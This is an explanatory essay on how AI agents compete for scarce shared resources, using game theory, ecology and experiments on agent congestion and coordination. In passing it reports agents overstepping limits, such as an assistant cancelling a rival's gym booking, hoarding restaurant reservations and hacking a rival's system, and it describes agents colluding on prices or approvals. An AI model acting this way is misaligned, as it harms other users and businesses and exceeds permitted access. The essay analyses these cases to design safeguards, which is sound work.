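# Competition between AI agents over shared scarce resources, and whether it needs separate safeguards

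## What scarcity means for AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal on somebody's behalf by taking a series of actions, usually with a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) choosing each step. Agents book appointments, buy goods, write software and operate other programs. Much of what they need is limited, such as appointments, network bandwidth and computing power, which was in short supply in 2026. When several agents together want more than there is, they compete, and the people they work for can lose out in two ways. An agent can take some of the resource, which leaves less for everyone else, or it can interfere with a particular rival, for example by cancelling the rival's booking. Researchers have long studied the first kind of harm, mostly in fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to software.

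Suppose ten people want to join the same Tuesday exercise class, which has six places. Each leaves the booking to their own AI agent. The agents exchange no messages and have no information about whom the others work for.

### Agents, users and tools

The word "agent" is older than language models. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which applies the word to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That definition would include a thermostat. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes an agent more narrowly, as an AI system that performs sequences of actions across connected tools and data sources to achieve a goal, with little or no human involvement in the steps between. It takes this description from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor, a privacy regulator.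 The EU's AI Act does not define the term. The narrower sense fits the gym example, in which a user types "get me into Tuesday's class" and never sees the individual requests that follow.

AI agents act through software tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, treats an agent's tools as defining its action space, the set of actions open to it. How far the agent proceeds without further prompting depends separately on the system's configuration. A booking agent with one tool for reading the timetable and another for requesting a place can do only those two things. With unrestricted access to the gym's booking interface, the same agent with the same goal can do whatever the interface permits, which may include changing other people's bookings.

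An agent's user is the person who makes the original request. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for whoever an agent acts for. In the gym example, the ten users are also the principals. The example is close to ordinary life, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agent products already in wide use.

### Rivalry, capacity and stock

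A resource is rival when one agent's use of a unit takes that unit away from the others. A place in the class is rival, but a weather forecast is not, since ten agents can read it as easily as one. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) wrote in *Governing the Commons* that "the fish harvested by one boat are not there for someone else." Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues call this property subtractability in *The Drama of the Commons*.

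Rivalry alone does no damage. If the class had twelve places, each booking would still use one up, but all ten people would get in. Scarcity begins when the agents want more units than there are. When each agent wants one unit, the capacity-to-population ratio (C/N) measures scarcity by dividing the number of units by the number of agents. Here it is 6/10, or 0.6. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) strongly emphasizes this ratio, partly because an operator can know it before deploying any agents.

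The six places are a capacity, an amount that agents can use in each period. There will be six again next Tuesday however many are used this Tuesday, and a place left empty tonight cannot be used next week. A stock, such as the fish in a lake, is a store that use runs down and that may regrow. Suppose the ten people shared a prepaid pass with sixty visits on it. Ten visits a week would empty the pass in six weeks and six a week would make it last ten, so using fewer now would leave more for later. Overuse matters more with a living stock, because how much regrows depends on how much is left. Ostrom contrasts a bridge, where too many users cause congestion, with a fishery, where too many can destroy the resource's ability to produce anything further. She adds that the distinction is not absolute, because traffic heavier than the engineers allowed for can wreck a bridge as well.

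It is also easier to keep people out of the gym than the lake. Ostrom's subject is the common-pool resource, which is large enough that excluding people is difficult. Booking software can refuse a request with very little effort, provided that someone has programmed it to check for violations. Similar software controls many of the resources that AI agents compete for, which makes rules easier to enforce than they were at sea.

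### Why good service to each user can be bad for all ten

Say that a place is worth $10 to each user. Booking opens at noon on Monday, first come, first served. Each agent can either ask once, by sending a single request at noon, or poll, by checking the page many times a second to try to get its request in first. Polling costs the user $2 in running fees. Every agent that polls gets in ahead of every agent that asks once, and chance decides between agents that made the same choice.

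An agent's payoff is, on average, what the result is worth to its user minus the cost. If all ten agents ask once, each has a 60% chance of getting a place worth $10, so each agent's payoff is $6. The same calculation gives the payoffs in the other cases.

| Payoff to one agent's user | No other agent polls | Five others poll | All nine others poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its agent asks once | $6 | $2 | $0 |
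| Its agent polls | $8 | $8 | $4 |

A best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other agents do. Polling is the best response in every column, and for the numbers in between, which makes it a dominant strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which every choice is a best response to the rest, so no agent could do better for its user by changing its own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for all ten agents to poll. Each user then ends up with $4, although each would have had $6 if all the agents had asked once. The ten users have spent $20 between them, but the class is no fuller and their chances of getting a place are the same.

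The cause is an externality, which here means a cost that an agent's choice places on others and that the agent does not count. If one of ten agents that ask once switches to polling, its user gains $2. The other nine now have five places between them, so each one's payoff falls from $6 to about $5.56, and together they lose $4. Dietz and colleagues explain the same problem in unregulated fishing, where each fisher considers the cost of his own effort but ignores the cost it adds for everyone else. As a result, the fleet fishes harder than is profitable for it as a whole.

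No agent in the story has malfunctioned or disobeyed. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a closely related problem, "competitive resource overreach", in which each agent's request is reasonable for its own task but together the requests exceed what the system can supply. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals want different things. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, likewise holds that making individual AI systems reliable is not enough.

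This result depends on polling costing only $2, though. If it cost $5, perhaps because someone had to sit at the screen all morning, the first person to poll would end up worse off ($5 instead of $6), but once everyone else was polling, it would be better to join them ($1 instead of nothing). That game has two equilibria, one where everyone polls and a better one where nobody does, and a group that starts in the better one has no reason to leave it. Dietz and colleagues report that some researchers thought this "assurance game" a better model of certain real commons than the prisoners' dilemma, in which self-interest leads two suspects to inform on each other although both would do better by keeping silent. AI agents plausibly make the better equilibrium harder to sustain, because they lower the cost of behaviour like polling. In the gym example, that equilibrium disappears once polling costs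 less than $4.

Hammond and colleagues give a similar, low-stakes case in which an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The losers are also fairly predictable. According to an interview published by McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business, first-come-first-served booking already favoured people with fast internet and free time at the right moment, and AI could widen the gap enormously. The table above shows this on a small scale, since a user whose agent asks a single time gets nothing once six agents poll.

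The group might avoid this outcome because the class runs every week. Dietz and colleagues note that the bleak prediction holds in experiments where people play once and cannot talk, but does not necessarily hold where they meet again or can communicate. It is unclear how far this applies to ten agents that cannot communicate with each other and whose users may change from week to week.

What happens when demand exceeds capacity also matters. The gym turns the seventh person away, but an overloaded server or power grid may fail for everyone. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) models the second situation. Each agent either requests a unit or stays out. Requesting earns +1 if total requests are within capacity and −1 if they exceed it, and staying out earns the reverse. With ten agents and a capacity of six, neither choice is always best, unlike in the polling case.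 An agent does better by requesting if few others do and by staying out if many do. The equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice are those with six or seven agents requesting, and there are 210 ways to choose which six request. The rule doesn't determine which agents stay out, and ten agents that reason identically from identical information will tend to all request or all stay out.

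### Safeguards on the agent and safeguards on the system

An agent-level safeguard applies to one agent, through its training or its instructions. For example, a user could tell the booking agent to ask only once. If the other nine agents poll, that user's payoff drops from $4 to zero, so whoever adopts the safeguard first ends up worse off. The safeguard works only if everybody adopts it, and Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much when private, self-interested developers build the agents independently.

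Giving each agent better information may not solve the problem either. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had language-model agents choose between two simulated servers, one of which had recovered from a loss of capacity. None of the agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, tried the recovered server after being reminded of the rules, but all of them chose it after seeing the record of a successful request. Yet once agents shared such evidence, groups built on each of the five models tested left capacity unused, which suggests that a group can fail to spread out across the available capacity even when every agent knows about it.

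A system-level safeguard is part of the environment that the agents share. One example is an allocation rule, which decides who gets how much of a resource. The gym could accept one request per member at any time before noon and then draw six names by lot. Polling would then cost $2 and gain nothing, so asking once would be the best response for every agent, even one told to do whatever it takes to get a place. Each user's payoff would return to $6. Four people would still miss the class, and the draw would ignore who wanted it most, but the wasteful race would end.

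Suppose the booking interface also lets any agent cancel anyone's request, and one agent cancels a rival's, as an AI assistant in Melbourne did on a gym's waiting list, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*. Nine names remain in the draw, so the agent's own user now has a 6/9 chance of a place instead of 6/10, and a payoff of about $6.67. The victim loses $6, and the other eight users gain 67 cents each, though they did nothing. Six people still attend, the class is full, and the ten payoffs still add up to $60, so a gym that monitored only the use of its places would notice nothing wrong. The obvious remedy is access control, a rule enforced by the system on which actions an agent may take and on whose data or property. Here, members could cancel only their own requests. But under the original first-come-first-served booking, that rule would still leave all ten agents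 polling for $4.

Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" as any outcome, among agents with partly differing goals, that could be better for some without being worse for others. Their examples range from depleting a common resource to extortion and hacking a rival system. This is a reasonable way to classify failures, but it doesn't show whether the same measures would prevent them.

Here, a safeguard covers a harm if, while it is in force, an agent either cannot cause that harm or does its user no good by causing it. If agents can harm each other both through what they take from a shared resource and through what they do to each other directly, does one set of safeguards cover both harms, or does each need its own rule? The question is about rules because a single program could easily enforce two of them. The gym example does not settle it. A gym could limit its interface so that an agent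 can only state its user's wish and the software decides everything else. Polling and cancelling would then be useless, but whether that gym has one safeguard or two is debatable.

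## Competing through a resource versus acting on a rival

Polling and cancelling both deprive someone else of a chance at the gym class. Polling gets an agent a place before its rivals, while cancelling removes a rival from the draw without taking a place. By the 1950s, ecologists studying species that eat the same food were distinguishing these two kinds of competition, and their definitions apply to software with little change.

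### Exploitation and interference

In exploitation competition, one organism uses up what another needs. The two do not have to meet. An insect that feeds by day can starve one that feeds by night if both live on the same plant. Among aphids that drink sap from the same host plants, one species cut the survival of another by 84%. In interference competition, one organism keeps another away from the resource. The ant *Novomessor cockerelli* plugs the nest entrances of red harvester ants with small stones, which makes it harder for them to forage but uses up no food.

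M. V. Brian put both terms in the title of a 1956 paper, *Exploitation and interference in interspecies competition*. Real cases often don't fit neatly into one category. Thomas Schoener (1983), in *Field experiments on interspecific competition*, listed six mechanisms: consuming a resource, occupying space first, growing over a neighbour, releasing harmful chemicals, defending a territory and clashing in chance encounters. Only consumption always counts as exploitation. Occupying space, for example, both uses it up and keeps others out. One species can also compete in both ways. For example, a native thrips (a tiny plant-eating insect) beat an invading one by spending more time both feeding and guarding its food.

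In resource competition, AI agents affect one another only by using up a limited resource they share. In interference, an agent changes a particular rival's position, options or information in some other way, such as by blocking, displacing or deceiving it.

The sociologists Robert Park and Ernest Burgess made a similar distinction for people in *Introduction to the Science of Sociology* (1921). They called competition "interaction without social contact" and thought that only plant communities showed it in pure form. In their account, competition among people becomes conflict once the competitors are conscious of each other as rivals. That criterion works less well for software. An agent can interfere with another without contact, by deleting a file with no information about whose it was. It can also have a full list of its competitors and still only request a place in the queue.

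These two kinds of competition do not cover every way of losing out. Ecologists use "apparent competition" for cases in which two prey species harm each other by feeding a predator that hunts both. When people introduced snowshoe hares to Newfoundland, the native arctic hares declined, and one explanation is that the snowshoe hares supported more lynx, which also hunted arctic hares. Similarly, one agent's spam could lead a website to block all automated visitors. Other agents would then lose access even though no one had used up anything they needed or targeted them.

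### Scramble and contest

Ecologists also divide competition into scramble and contest. A. J. Nicholson introduced these terms in *An outline of the dynamics of animal populations* (1954) to describe how a shortage affects the competitors. In a scramble, they all get some of the resource but perhaps none gets enough, whereas in a contest the winners get everything they need and the losers get nothing. This distinction is different from the one between exploitation and interference, although some accounts treat scramble and contest as other names for them.

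Suppose ten agents each need ten minutes on a processor to finish a job, but only sixty minutes are available. If the processor splits the time evenly, each agent gets six minutes and none finishes, which is a scramble. If it serves the agents one after another, six finish and four never start, which is a contest. Only the allocation rule differs between the two cases. In both, the agents use all sixty minutes and none of them acts on another.

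So a contest can have clear winners without interference. Tall trees take most of the light from small ones by growing above them. Interference also doesn't always produce clear winners. If all ten agents at the gym kept cancelling each other's requests at random, they would waste a lot of effort and end up with about the same chances. Even if the same six people attended the class every week, you couldn't tell from the attendance list whether their agents were faster or had sabotaged their rivals.

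### The formal version

In game theory, an agent's payoff can depend on everything that every other agent does. An aggregative game, a term that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1970, is much simpler. Agent i's payoff has the form

uᵢ(xᵢ, X), where X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

Here xᵢ is the amount that agent i uses or requests, and X is the total for all n agents. Agent i's payoff does not depend on who its rivals are or how they divide the rest of X. Nine rivals that request one unit each have the same effect on agent i as one rival that requests nine. A small increase in use by rival j does as much harm as the same increase by rival k (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂uᵢ/∂xₖ). The polling game has this form, with X as the number of agents that poll, so its payoff table needed only a count of the other agents that poll.

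With interference, the payoff also depends on what particular rivals do to agent i:

uᵢ(xᵢ, X, a₁ᵢ, a₂ᵢ, …),

where aⱼᵢ is what agent j does to agent i apart from using the resource. The gym's draw shows why the extra terms are necessary. Say that ten agents have asked for a place, and agent 7 then cancels one request. If it cancels agent 5's, agent 4's payoff rises to about $6.67. If it cancels agent 4's, that payoff drops to nothing. Agent 4 made the same request in both cases and nine names remained in the draw in both cases, so no function of x₄ and X alone can give both payoffs.

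The formula is best applied to each server separately, with its own total, because agents suffer only from the load on the server they share. An agent may therefore do better or worse depending on which rivals the operator has placed on its server. The formula also leaves out motives. Agent j may have chosen a large xⱼ to hurt agent i, but if the only effect is a larger X, agent i is no worse off than if j had simply been greedy. A cap on X protects agent i in either case, but it cannot restore a booking that a rival has cancelled.

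### Two tests

An agent can use a resource and act on a particular rival in the same step, which makes the definitions hard to apply. Two thought experiments help to sort such cases, though they are not an established method.

The substitution test replaces an agent's rivals with an anonymous load, a program that requests the same amounts of the resource at the same times and does nothing else. If the agent does exactly as well as before, its rivals affected it only through the resource. If its result changes, they also affected it in some other way.

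In the abundance test, we imagine that the resource is unlimited, so every agent that asks gets all it wants. If no agent would still gain by setting another back, the conflict was about the resource.

The substitution test concerns how a harm comes about. It follows directly from the definitions, so it decides which kind of harm it is. The abundance test concerns the reason for causing the harm. The two tests disagree about cancelling a rival's request. An anonymous load would never cancel anybody's request, so cancelling is interference. But nobody would bother to cancel one if the class had unlimited places, so the motive is scarcity.

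| Case | Would an anonymous load do the same harm? | Would an unlimited resource remove the motive? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbidding a rival | Yes | Yes | Resource competition |
| Jumping a queue | No | Yes | Interference |
| Flooding a server to shut a rival out: server capacity as the resource | Yes | No | Resource competition |
| The same flood: class places as the resource | No | Yes | Interference |
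| Hoarding | Yes | Yes | Resource competition |
| Undercutting another seller | Yes | Yes | Resource competition |

**Outbidding.** A cloud provider auctions an hour of processor time, and agent A's $12 bid beats agent B's $10 bid. The formula above doesn't quite fit an auction, because B's payoff depends on the highest rival bid instead of the sum, but B would still have lost to a $12 bid from anyone. Now suppose A values the hour at only $5 and bids $12 to stop B from finishing a job for a customer A wants. A still harms B through the resource, so this is resource competition. But unlimited processor time would not end the conflict, because A and B would still be competing for the customer.

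**Jumping a queue.** Polling also puts an agent ahead of others, but nobody has a position to lose until the gym accepts a request. Once the gym has put B sixth on a waiting list, A can get ahead only by changing B's position. Wanting to be served first therefore leads to resource competition before the list exists and to interference afterwards. The line between the two depends partly on the gym's rules, because B has no position for A to take until a rule assigns one. If the gym openly sold priority, buying it would be much closer to outbidding.

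Flooding a server is the hardest case. Suppose A sends a million requests to the booking server so that B's request cannot get through. A million anonymous requests would shut B out equally well, so A and B are competing for server capacity. But A really wants a place in the class. A needs only one place, and an anonymous request for one place would have left B free to ask for another. With respect to places, then, the flood is interference. The tests disagree whichever resource one picks, and the case can't be settled until someone specifies the resource. Traders have used a similar tactic, quote stuffing, in which they flood an exchange with orders that they cancel almost at once.

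**Hoarding.** If an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town, other diners have the same trouble finding one as they would if an anonymous program held those bookings. Hoarding is therefore resource competition, even if most of the tables stay empty. X has to include what agents hold as well as what they consume, or the restaurants will appear to have plenty of room. An agent that hoards to deprive one particular rival is in the same position as the bidder who pays $12 for an hour worth $5.

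**Sellers and customers.** When sellers compete, the scarce resource is the customers' business. In the market that *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* simulates, the cheapest seller gets the sale and earns its price minus its cost, tied sellers split that profit, and the others earn nothing. Undercutting is resource competition because a seller that loses to an $11 offer loses the same amount whoever made it. Posting a false review of a rival would be interference.

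Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement, fits neither kind. *Emergent Risks* defines it as a situation in which the sellers together earn more than they would under competition, and each would lose in the long run by charging less, because the others would respond. If a fixed list of prices replaced a seller's rivals, the list could not respond, and the seller would do best to undercut it. The substitution test therefore does show that the sellers were influencing each other, but they gain from this influence while customers pay higher prices.

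The collusion case also exposes a weakness in the substitution test. Fishing crews may fish harder after a rival's heavy catch purely because they see fewer fish. An anonymous load would not respond this way, so over several rounds the test can wrongly indicate interference. Applying it one round at a time is safest.

### Why this is not the economists' distinction

Economists divide externalities into pecuniary and technological ones, a distinction that goes back to Jacob Viner's *Cost Curves and Supply Curves* (1931). A pecuniary externality affects other people only through prices, as when newcomers to a town push up the rent. A technological externality affects them directly, as when a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing.

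The division matters for efficiency. Suppose the gym auctions its six places to ten users, who value a place at $1, $2 and so on up to $10. Each bids that amount, and the six highest bidders all pay the highest losing bid, which is $4. If an eleventh user arrives who values a place at $7.50, the price rises to $5. The user who bid $5 drops out, losing a place worth $1 more than its old price, and the other five original winners each pay $1 more. The original users lose $6 in total, but the gym takes in $6 more, so the group as a whole gains the newcomer's $2.50. By contrast, one more request to an overloaded server slows down all the others, and nobody receives what they lose. Pecuniary externalities can still cause inefficiency when markets are incomplete or people lack information, as Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986.

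Resource competition and interference can each involve either pecuniary or technological externalities. Outbidding a rival is resource competition through a price, and overloading a free server is resource competition without one. Cancelling a rival's booking is interference without a price. Spreading a false rumour about a rival seller is interference that works at least partly through a price, because it lowers what the rival can charge. Classifying an externality as pecuniary or technological helps to decide whether a harm wastes anything overall, but it does not show whether limiting total use would prevent the harm.

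### How recent risk lists draw the line

Several recent lists of risks from groups of AI agents cover both kinds of harm, but none draws quite this distinction between them.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures mainly by what the agents want. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. They therefore class depleting a shared resource as conflict, along with military escalation and extortion, though under its own subheading, "social dilemmas". In their hacking example, the attacker interferes with a rival's supply by limiting the resources available to its system.

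Their criterion for conflict, whether some could gain without others losing, also gives an odd result in the gym example. It counts the race in which all ten agents poll as conflict, since all ten users would prefer that each agent asked only once. But taken literally, it excludes a cancellation that has no downside for the agent, because afterwards nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A definition based on efficiency can therefore miss interference that only redistributes the resource.

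*Emergent Risks* explicitly distinguishes two problems that can arise when agents share a resource, excess total demand and capture by a few agents. In competitive resource overreach, total demand is so high that the group's performance collapses, even though some feasible division of the resource would have worked. In priority monopolization, a subset of the agents takes nearly all of the capacity over some period, while at least one agent outside the subset gets less than the minimum it needs for its task.

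This is closer to scramble and contest than to resource competition and interference. The formula for monopolization measures only how much each agent received. Over a single week, the gym's fair draw would satisfy it, because six people take every place and four get none. The paper's wording is narrower than its formula, because it describes agents that "strategically capture" the resource. In the paper's experiment, an agent can also move a rival of its choice to the front of the queue. That power is interference, but an agent with one very large, honest job could satisfy the formula without it.

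Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, come closest to separating the two kinds. Their study for the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute sorts seventeen risks into seven categories. "Resource management risks" include the inefficient use of a shared resource, while "coalition-building risks" include tacit collusion and the control of a large population of agents by a small group. Neither category clearly covers a lone agent that cancels a rival's booking, since it has built no coalition and may not have wasted any of the resource. The resource category also includes discriminatory allocation, which can be the fault of whoever divides the resource rather than the agents competing for it. Darius and colleagues leave how to prevent these risks to later work.

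The most practical of the four lists comes from a company setting. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, sort thirteen risks by the type of work the agents are doing and by what the organisation needs to preserve while they do it. One family covers actions that stay within each agent's own limits but recur across agents or over time. It mixes the two kinds of risk. In one case, the support, retention and billing agents each grant a customer a permitted credit, and together they exceed the company's cap on compensation. The cap works like a limited resource, and it makes no difference which agents used it up. The same family includes "reciprocal approval collusion", in which two agents persistently favour each other's requests, so approval depends on which agent is asking.

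Ma and colleagues identify a shared running ledger as the place to enforce the compensation cap. A ledger that recorded only total payments could stop the three agents from overspending, but it would not show that two agents were approving each other's requests while the total stayed under the cap.

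## Overload when agents share a fixed capacity

A gym class, a compensation cap and an hour of processor time all have a fixed capacity, and agents overload it when their combined requests in one period exceed it. Sometimes this happens because asking for more is a dominant strategy, as polling was at the gym. At other times, each agent would do better to stay away when there is a crowd but can't predict whether there will be one. The two kinds of overload look much the same from outside, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

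### Congestion games and the price of anarchy

In a congestion game, each agent chooses which resources to use, and how well a resource performs depends only on how many agents have chosen it. A lecture from the University of Edinburgh gives the example of agents picking paths through a network, where each link gets slower as more paths cross it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and, as *The Coordination Gap* (2026) explains, used a potential function to prove that every such game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice.

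The potential function gives a single number for the whole arrangement of agents. Imagine that agents join each resource one at a time, and add up the delay that each would meet on joining:

Φ = Σᵣ [dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(nᵣ)],

where nᵣ is the number of agents on resource r and dᵣ(k) is the delay there with k agents. When one agent moves to another resource, its old delay drops out of the sum and its new delay enters it, so Φ changes by exactly as much as the agent's own delay does. Every switch that saves an agent time therefore lowers Φ. There are only so many possible arrangements, so the switching has to stop somewhere, and where it stops no agent can gain by moving alone.

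That equilibrium may still be a poor one. The price of anarchy measures how poor an equilibrium can be by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost. Suppose ten agents each have a job to run. An old server takes ten minutes however many jobs it has, and a new server takes one minute for each job on it. If all ten agents use the new server, each waits ten minutes and none can do better by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a total wait of 100 minutes. Putting five jobs on each server gives the lowest possible total, 25 + 50 = 75 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 100/75, or about 1.33. The gym's polling race involves payoffs rather than costs, and the corresponding ratio is $60 to $40, or 1.5.

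Adding capacity can make every job slower. Suppose ten agents each have a job that needs a translation and then a summary. Site A has a fast translator and a slow summariser, and site B has the reverse. A slow machine always takes eleven minutes, while a fast one takes as many minutes as there are jobs using it. Jobs can't move between sites, so five go to each site, and every job takes 5 + 11 = 16 minutes. The operator then opens a free, instant link from A to B. Even with all ten jobs, a fast machine takes only ten minutes, so every agent now uses A's translator and B's summariser, and every job takes 10 + 10 = 20 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, which researchers have observed on roads in New York, Boston and Seoul, according to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026).

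Rosenthal's argument assumes that agents switch one at a time. AI agents that all react to the same information may switch together and never reach the equilibrium. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had fifty agents, all running on the same small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads every day. With n of the N agents on a road, the trip took 20 + 80n/N minutes. An equal split gave everyone a sixty-minute trip and was both the best arrangement and the only stable one. In one run where agents saw only their own recent travel times, they started the second day divided 29 to 21. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, 19 of the other 21 stayed, and the split became 2 to 48. Across ten such runs, almost every agent changed roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes. The price of anarchy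 doesn't capture this loss, because the agents never settled into an equilibrium.

### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) contains the best-known model of people trying to avoid a crowd, set at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In the usual version, 100 people decide each week whether to go, knowing how many came in earlier weeks but without talking to each other. The evening is enjoyable only if no more than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody does.

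Arthur concluded that there is no correct way to forecast attendance. His simulated drinkers instead had various rules of thumb and relied on whichever had worked best lately. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes his explanation of why this works. If 70% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people, only about 30 people come, which discredits those rules and favours the ones that forecast about 30. *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (Arthur, 1994), an earlier version of the paper, adds that individual beliefs never settle down, although the group as a whole reaches a stable pattern. Attendance stays near 60 because the rules vary, which is a reason to worry about a hundred agents that all run on one model.

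Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the story into the minority game in 1997, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*. An odd number of players each pick one of two options, and whoever is on the smaller side wins. People coordinate fairly well in some games of this kind. *The Coordination Gap* reports that in experiments where players decide whether to enter a market with limited room, the number of entrants ends up close to capacity, though individual choices remain hard to predict. But Mori and Johnson cite other congestion experiments in which people swung between extremes and rarely reached an equilibrium.

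How much crowding to expect depends on the payoffs. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) sets language-model agents a bar game in which an agent earns 10 by going to an uncrowded bar, loses 2 by going to a crowded one, and earns 1 by staying home. If q is the chance that an agent who goes will find a crowd, going is worth 10(1 − q) − 2q on average, which equals the payoff for staying home when q = 0.75. Agents that randomise in equilibrium will therefore find a crowd three out of every four times they go, because the large payoff from an uncrowded bar makes up for the frequent losses. So a high rate of overload is not, by itself, evidence that the agents reasoned badly.

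In equilibria without randomness, the drawback is instead that the same people stay home every week. *AI-Farol* (2026) cites a proof that every Nash equilibrium of the ordinary bar problem is either unfair or inefficient.

### Requesting at random

If agents cannot communicate, they can at least let chance decide who holds back. Mori and Johnson compare their language-model agents with a random baseline, in which each of N agents requests one unit with probability C/N, independently of the rest. Average demand then equals the capacity C. Actual demand varies from round to round, and the probability of overload is

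P(A > C) = 1 − Σ (N choose a)(C/N)ᵃ(1 − C/N)ᴺ⁻ᵃ, summed over a = 0, 1, …, C,

where A is the number of requests. With three agents and one unit, each agent requests with probability 1/3. The chance of no requests is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance of exactly one is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. That leaves 7/27, or 25.9%, for overload. With four agents and two units, each agent tosses a fair coin. Three of them request in 4 of the 16 equally likely outcomes and all four do in 1, so the system overloads 5/16 of the time, or 31.25%.

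| Agents and capacity | Spare capacity | Exactly full | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 1 unit | 29.6% | 44.4% | 25.9% |
| 4 agents, 2 units | 31.25% | 37.5% | 31.25% |
| 10 agents, 6 units (the gym) | 36.7% | 25.1% | 38.2% |

An operator who worries more about overload than waste can choose a lower probability. If the four agents each request a quarter of the time, overload drops to about 5%, but average demand falls to one unit, half the capacity. This trade-off is much smaller in large groups. With 1,000 agents and 600 units, demand under the C/N rule has a standard deviation of only about 15. An average demand of 560 would leave about 7% of the capacity idle and overload the system roughly once in 200 rounds. Mori and Johnson tested groups of three or four agents, where chance matters most.

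A self-interested agent would break this rule. In Mori and Johnson's game, requesting wins if demand stays within capacity, and staying out wins if it doesn't. Suppose there are two units and three of four agents each toss a fair coin to decide whether to request one. If the fourth always requests, it wins half the time, when at most one of the others requests. If it always stays out, it wins only one time in eight, when all three others request. It therefore does best by always requesting, but the system then overloads in 50% of rounds, up from 31.25% when all four toss coins. If all four agents keep adjusting until neither choice is better, each requests about 65% of the time, and overload reaches about 57%.

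With four agents and two units, there are two sensible baselines for the overload rate: 31.25% if something makes the agents follow the C/N rule, and about 57% if each one randomises to maximise its own score. Mori and Johnson note a similar trade-off between safety and payoff for three agents and one unit, where the request probability that produces the most winners, 1/2, raises overload from 25.9% to 50%.

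### When agents choose alike

The baseline also depends on the agents choosing independently. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, where 0 means that their choices are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same, the variance of demand is

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where p is each agent's probability of requesting. With four independent coin-tossers the variance is 1. With ρ = 1 it is 4, because either all four request or none do. Overload then rises from 31.25% to 50%, and it is always an overload by two units, whereas independent agents usually exceed capacity by one. In every other round both units go unused.

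Agents may also act in separate blocs, with all members of a bloc making the same choice. If blocs choose independently and each requests the resource half the time, the variance of demand is a quarter of the sum of the squared bloc sizes. That sum is 7 for seven separate agents, 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 for blocs of 3, 3 and 1, and 49 for a single bloc of seven. Two blocs and a lone agent are therefore safer than a single bloc, but less safe than seven agents that choose independently.

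Correlation is only one way to misuse a capacity, though. The other is for agents to lean steadily in the wrong direction, and a second part of the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues separates the two. Let f be the share of agents that take the road which was less crowded the day before. The average trip then takes

60 + 160[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f] minutes.

The first term in the brackets is the lean and the second is the fluctuation. Fifty independent coin-tossers have no lean and very little fluctuation, and average 60.8 minutes. Agents that received a daily tip naming the less crowded road did almost as well, at 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were likely to follow the tip and crowd that road. About 96% of the agents now used the same road, with hardly any fluctuation, and the average trip took 95 minutes. The agents kept avoiding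 the empty road, for a hundred days in the longer runs, although with a typical split of 47 to 3, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

This coordination failure is strange because no agent had an incentive to take part in it. It also depends partly on the model. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction after the warning but didn't converge on one road. Twelve groups of twenty people stayed close to an equal split, whether they were given the warning or plain travel times. When people and agents shared the roads, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With fifteen agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Total travel time fell, but the agents' users bore most of what remained.

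Variety among the agents helped here, as it did in Arthur's bar. In groups of twenty, the average trip took 71 minutes when all the agents saw the previous day's travel times, 95 when all of them saw the tip and warning, and 65 when five saw the warning and fifteen saw the times. Agents that saw the times tended to overcrowd the better road, and the five that stayed away from it partly offset this. An operator could deliberately give agents different information, but only if it controls what each agent sees.

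### Do more capable models overload more often?

Mori and Johnson tested 154 language-model agents in 43 runs of the bar game, each lasting 30 to 100 rounds. Groups of three or four agents shared a capacity of one or two units. Each agent could see the group size (N), the capacity (C), the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, and its own results. Each agent had instructions to maximise its total score, and many prompts also assigned a personality, such as optimist, contrarian or trend-follower.

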